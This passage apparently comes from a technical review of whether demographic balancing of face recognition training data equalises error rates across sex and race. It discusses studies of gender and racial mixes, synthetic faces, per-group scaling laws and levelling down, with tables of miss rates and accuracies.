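In face recognition, each class is one person, and the datasets assign each person one sex and one race, so every class belongs to only one group. Training sets therefore cannot be balanced across combinations of class and group, as they could in the chest X-ray studies, which had sick and healthy patients of both sexes.

### What is left to balance

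Suppose a training set has 100 photographs each of three men and one woman. Crossing four people with two sexes gives eight cells, of which four are empty, and reweighting cannot fill the empty ones. The joint-balance weight, P(Y)P(A) / P(Y,A), where Y is the person and A is their sex, also increases the imbalance between men and women. Because each person belongs to one group, P(Y,A) equals P(Y) and the weight reduces to P(A), which is 0.75 for the men and 0.25 for the woman. Men's share of the weighted data rises from 75% to 90%.

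An engineer can equalise the number of people per group or the number of photographs, but equalising one does not guarantee that the other is equal. BUPT-BalancedFace, a common training set, has 7,000 people in each of four racial categories. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) count 326,484 photographs of Caucasian people in the set but only 275,095 of Indian people.

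A face recognition system is used on people who were not in its training set. Developers train a network to tell the people in that set apart, then remove its final layer and keep the list of numbers that the network computes for each face. The system compares the lists for two photographs and accepts them as the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold. A false match occurs when it accepts photographs of two different people, and a miss when it rejects two photographs of the same person. Equalised odds here requires every group to have the same false match rate and the same miss rate at a shared threshold.

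### Five mixes of women and men

Face recognition is usually less accurate for women than for men, and many researchers suspected that a shortage of women in the training data was the cause. To test this, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 networks using three loss functions and seven versions of each of two photograph collections. Five versions of each collection had the same number of people and the same number of photographs but different shares of women.

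The table gives miss rates in percent for the most accurate combination of loss function and collection, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. MORPH contains photographs taken in a controlled setting, and IJB-B contains celebrity images and videos from the web.

| Women in training | MORPH Caucasian, men | Same, women | MORPH African American, men | Same, women | IJB-B, men | Same, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
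| 100% | 9.1 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 64.6 | 80.6 |
| 75% | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 61.8 | 75.8 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 48.3 | 72.9 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 56.6 | 77.1 |
| 0% | 0.5 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 61.2 | 79.6 |

The networks trained on equal numbers of women and men missed women three to six times as often as men on MORPH. The gap was smallest when the training set was 75% women, both on the three test sets in the table and on a fourth where errors were very rare. The paper's abstract states that a mostly male training set minimises the gap, but its tables and conclusions support 75% women. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review, also interprets the results as favouring 75% women.

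Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. The general pattern is better supported, because a separate comparison with larger, evenly split training sets also found higher accuracy for men in 22 of 24 cases.

Albiero and colleagues balanced those training sets by removing men. With the best combination, removing men raised the miss rate for women on MORPH Caucasian from 0.6% to 0.9%, even though every photograph of a woman stayed in the training set. The photographs of men had evidently helped the network recognise women. With an older loss function, removing men improved results for both sexes.

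### Eighty-nine racial mixes

Gwilliam and colleagues built 89 training sets from BUPT-BalancedFace, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person, and varied only the racial mix. They tested on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which has 6,000 pairs of photographs for each of the same four categories. Their measure of bias is the variance of the four accuracies. Here are five of the mixes, with accuracy in percent:

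| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, rest even | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| 60% African, rest even | 76.0 | 72.1 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% African, 50% Caucasian | 76.4 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 15.2 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |

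The even mix did not have the smallest variance. Gwilliam and colleagues highlight the second row, where a slightly larger African share cut the variance without lowering the mean. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the even mix's variance was probably high by chance. They tried 22 other mixes in which every group's share was between 23% and 30%. The average variance of those mixes was 11.4, and 21 of them had a lower variance than the even mix, whichever group had the extra people. Small shifts in opposite directions should not all lower the variance.

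When 60% of the training faces were African, every group did at least as well as with the even mix. With half African and half Caucasian faces, accuracy rose even for Asian and Indian people, who were absent from the training set. Gwilliam and colleagues also trained networks on 7,000 people of one race, five times for each race. Networks trained on Caucasian faces were right for 76.4% of the Asian pairs, compared with 71.8% for those trained on Asian faces.

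When the researchers added a fixed number of photographs to one group's data, photographs of people already in it almost always helped more than photographs of new people.

### Newer training sets

Training on equal numbers of people from each group has not equalised error rates for newer networks either. Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, trained on all 28,000 people in BUPT-BalancedFace. Accuracy on RFW was 96.7% for Caucasian, 94.9% for Indian, 94.2% for Asian and 93.4% for African faces, so the error rate for African faces was twice that for Caucasian faces.

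They also found that people within a racial category do not contribute equally to accuracy. They used a classifier to score how clearly each person's photographs belonged to their category, then kept only half of the African people in the training set. Accuracy on African faces was 92.8% when they kept the highest scorers, 91.9% when they chose at random and 90.0% when they kept the lowest scorers. Some of the low scorers may have been mislabelled.

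*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) compares BUPT-BalancedFace with BUPT-GlobalFace, whose racial mix roughly follows the world's population. It measures inequality with a version of the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all groups have the same error rate and 1 if one group has all the errors. BFW is a second balanced test set.

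| Test set | Training set | Inequality of misses | Inequality of false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFW | Balanced | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| | World mix | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| BFW | Balanced | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| | World mix | 0.13 | 0.82 |

The balanced set made misses less equal on both tests but false matches much more equal on BFW. The balanced set is also smaller, with 28,000 people against 38,000, so the racial mix may not explain all of these differences. The false match figures for RFW are weak evidence. Across all the methods in the paper, they differ in steps of about 2/33, which suggests that they are based on only about 11 false matches.

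Linghu and colleagues criticise the usual practice of reporting accuracy with a separate threshold for each group, because a real system uses one threshold for everyone. When they switched to a larger network, the spread of accuracies measured with separate thresholds shrank from 0.93 to 0.67 points, but at a shared threshold the rates of both misses and false matches became less equal across groups.

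### Synthetic faces

A face generator can supply any number of people from each group. *VariFace* (2024) describes one designed to represent minority groups better. According to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review, a system trained on VariFace's synthetic faces reached 95.9% accuracy on RFW for Caucasian people and 91.8% for Asian people. Accuracy was highest for Caucasian people with every training set in that comparison. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) found larger racial gaps after training on synthetic faces than after training on real ones.

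In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) generated 500,000 images of 10,000 invented people, with age, race and gender evenly distributed. They divided each group's miss rate by the overall miss rate, so a ratio of 1 means parity. The highest ratio on BFW was 1.01, closer to parity than the 1.06 and 1.10 for two other synthetic sets.

This is weak evidence for balancing, because Karpukhin and colleagues did not train on an unbalanced set from the same generator. Their network was also larger than at least one of the others, and its overall accuracy was lower. Low accuracy by itself pushes the ratio towards 1. If a system misses 1% of one group and 2% of another of equal size, the ratio of the second group's miss rate to the overall rate is 1.33. If it misses 60% and 64%, that ratio is 1.03, although the gap between the groups is four times as large.

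Groups with equal numbers of synthetic people may also differ in how varied those people are. For combinations of race and age that were rare in the generator's training data, many of the synthetic people looked too much alike, and Karpukhin and colleagues had to filter them out.

### Why equal numbers can be unequally hard

One group's faces can be harder for a network to tell apart than another's. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that photographs of the same woman received lower similarity scores than photographs of the same man, while photographs of two different women received higher scores than photographs of two different men. The lower scores cause more missed matches for women, and the higher scores cause more false matches. Both differences persisted when the researchers limited the photographs to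 neutral expressions, to level heads or to uncovered foreheads, and when they trained on equal numbers of men and women.

A group's apparent difficulty also depends partly on the choice of image pairs in the test set. In *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, Wu and Bowyer (2023) argue that the numbers of people and images in a test set do not determine its difficulty. Their own test set balances head pose, image quality and brightness. Caucasian faces are the easiest on RFW, which deliberately includes hard pairs of different people, but Indian faces were the easiest on both test sets in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*.

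Training photographs can differ in similar ways. Asian and Indian faces fill more of the image in BUPT-BalancedFace than in RFW, and Gwilliam and colleagues suspect that this affected their results. A group's share of the training data can also matter more for some groups than for others because of how separate the groups are inside the network, which *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* examines.

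### A scaling law for each group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe how a group's error depends on the amount of data:

error of group g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total from all groups. The first term, scaled by σ_g², shrinks only with more data from that group, while the second shrinks with more data from any group. The exponents p and q set how quickly the two terms shrink, and δ_g is the error that remains with unlimited data.

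Suppose that p and q are both 1/2, that there are 20,000 photographs, and that the second term adds 1 percentage point to each group's error. Group A has σ² = 200 and δ = 1, and group B has σ² = 400 and δ = 2. With 10,000 photographs each, A's error is 200/100 + 1 + 1 = 4% and B's is 400/100 + 1 + 2 = 7%, so a gap of 3 percentage points remains even with equal group sizes.

| Photographs of A | Photographs of B | Error, A (%) | Error, B (%) |
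|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 7,730 | 12,270 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 2,500 | 17,500 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The second row has the lowest average error if both groups are equally common when the system is used. Rolf and colleagues prove that average error is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is its share of the population. The third row, with about 87.5% of its photographs from B, minimises the higher of the two groups' error rates for a set of 20,000 photographs. This lowers B's error by 1 point and raises A's by 2.

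In the last row, the engineer collects 30,000 more photographs of B and discards none of A, so both errors fall. A gap of 1 point remains, and closing it would take 160,000 photographs of B. If δ for B were 3 or more, no number of photographs of B would close the gap.

The law is a rough guide. When Rolf and colleagues fitted it to five datasets, none of them for face recognition, it followed the overall trends, but the estimated constants were unstable. In a trial with book reviews, they used a small first sample to predict the best mix for a larger one. On average, the predicted mix gave a lower worst-group error than an even mix, without raising overall error. For the largest sample, though, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost 0% to 82% across repetitions.

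The law also assumes that data from any other group help equally and never reduce accuracy. The networks that recognised Asian faces better after training on Caucasian ones contradict this. Rolf and colleagues themselves also found that leaving out one source of skin images improved accuracy on the others.

### Difficulty against scarcity

Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, varied difficulty and group share separately. They began with artificial data for men and women, with equal classes, and made the task harder for women by flipping some of the women's labels. With no flipped labels, equal shares of men and women gave the smallest gap between the groups. As they flipped more labels, it took a larger share of women to minimise the gap. The mix with the smallest gap also had the highest overall accuracy.

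The next experiment used real photographs from CelebA, with hair colour as the class and equal numbers of images at first for each combination of hair colour and sex. Accuracy was lower for men. Raising men's share of the training set to 80% narrowed the gap by 3.4 points and increased overall accuracy by about half a point. If the test set had equal numbers of men and women, that means accuracy rose by about 2 points for men and fell by about 1 for women. For chest X-rays, an even mix left little difference between the sexes, and a training set with 40% men was slightly better.

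Claucich and colleagues call a group harder if the model does worse on it after training on equal numbers of examples from each group. This definition names the remaining gap without explaining it. They acknowledge that one group's examples may be less varied than the other's.

They also averaged the predictions of up to 20 networks. With 80% men in CelebA, this narrowed the accuracy gap by raising accuracy 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women.

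### Helping a group and closing a gap

Adding training data for an underrepresented group often helps that group. When women's share of the training set rose from zero to a quarter, their miss rate on MORPH Caucasian fell from 5.1% to 3.5%. It fell to 2.6% when their share reached half, and hardly changed when their share rose further. Neto and colleagues removed half the people in each racial category in turn. Each time, accuracy for the reduced category fell by 0.9 to 1.5 points, more than for any other category.

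Giving a small group more than its population share of the training data can also improve overall accuracy. If two groups are equally hard and p is 1/2, Rolf and colleagues' formula minimises average error across the whole population by giving a group with 10% of the population about 19% of the training data.

However, a gap can also narrow because the better-served group does worse, which researchers call levelling down. The next table separates the two effects, in percentage points of accuracy. Albiero and colleagues define accuracy as the share of matching pairs that the system accepts.

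| Source | Change in training data | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albiero and colleagues, MORPH African American | Women from 50% to 75% | Women +0.4 | Men −0.3 | 1.3 to 0.6 |
| Albiero and colleagues, IJB-B | Women from 50% to 75% | Women −2.9 | Men −13.5 | 24.6 to 14.0 |
| Neto and colleagues | Half of Caucasian people removed | African +0.1 | Caucasian −1.1 | 3.3 to 2.1 |
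| Gwilliam and colleagues | Even mix to 25% African, 75% Asian | African −0.2 | Caucasian −8.6 | 9.0 to 0.5 |
| Gwilliam and colleagues | Even mix to 60% African | African +4.3 | Caucasian 0.0 | 9.0 to 4.8 |

The smallest variance among the 89 mixes comes almost entirely from levelling down, because that mix has no Caucasian faces. The mix with 60% African faces leaves a larger gap but is better for African people and no worse for anyone else, so choosing by the gap alone would lead to the wrong mix.

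Whether a method levels down also depends on what it is compared with. Neto and colleagues used their scores to choose which 14,000 of the 28,000 people to remove, which left uneven numbers per category. The four accuracies then lay within 1.3 points of each other, compared with 3.8 points when they removed the same number at random, and the average was 91.75% both times. If only 14,000 people can be used for training, selecting them by score rather than at random raises accuracy on African and Asian faces and lowers it on Caucasian faces. But if all 28,000 are available, removing half of them by score lowers accuracy for every group, including on African faces, where it falls from 93.4% to 91.0%.
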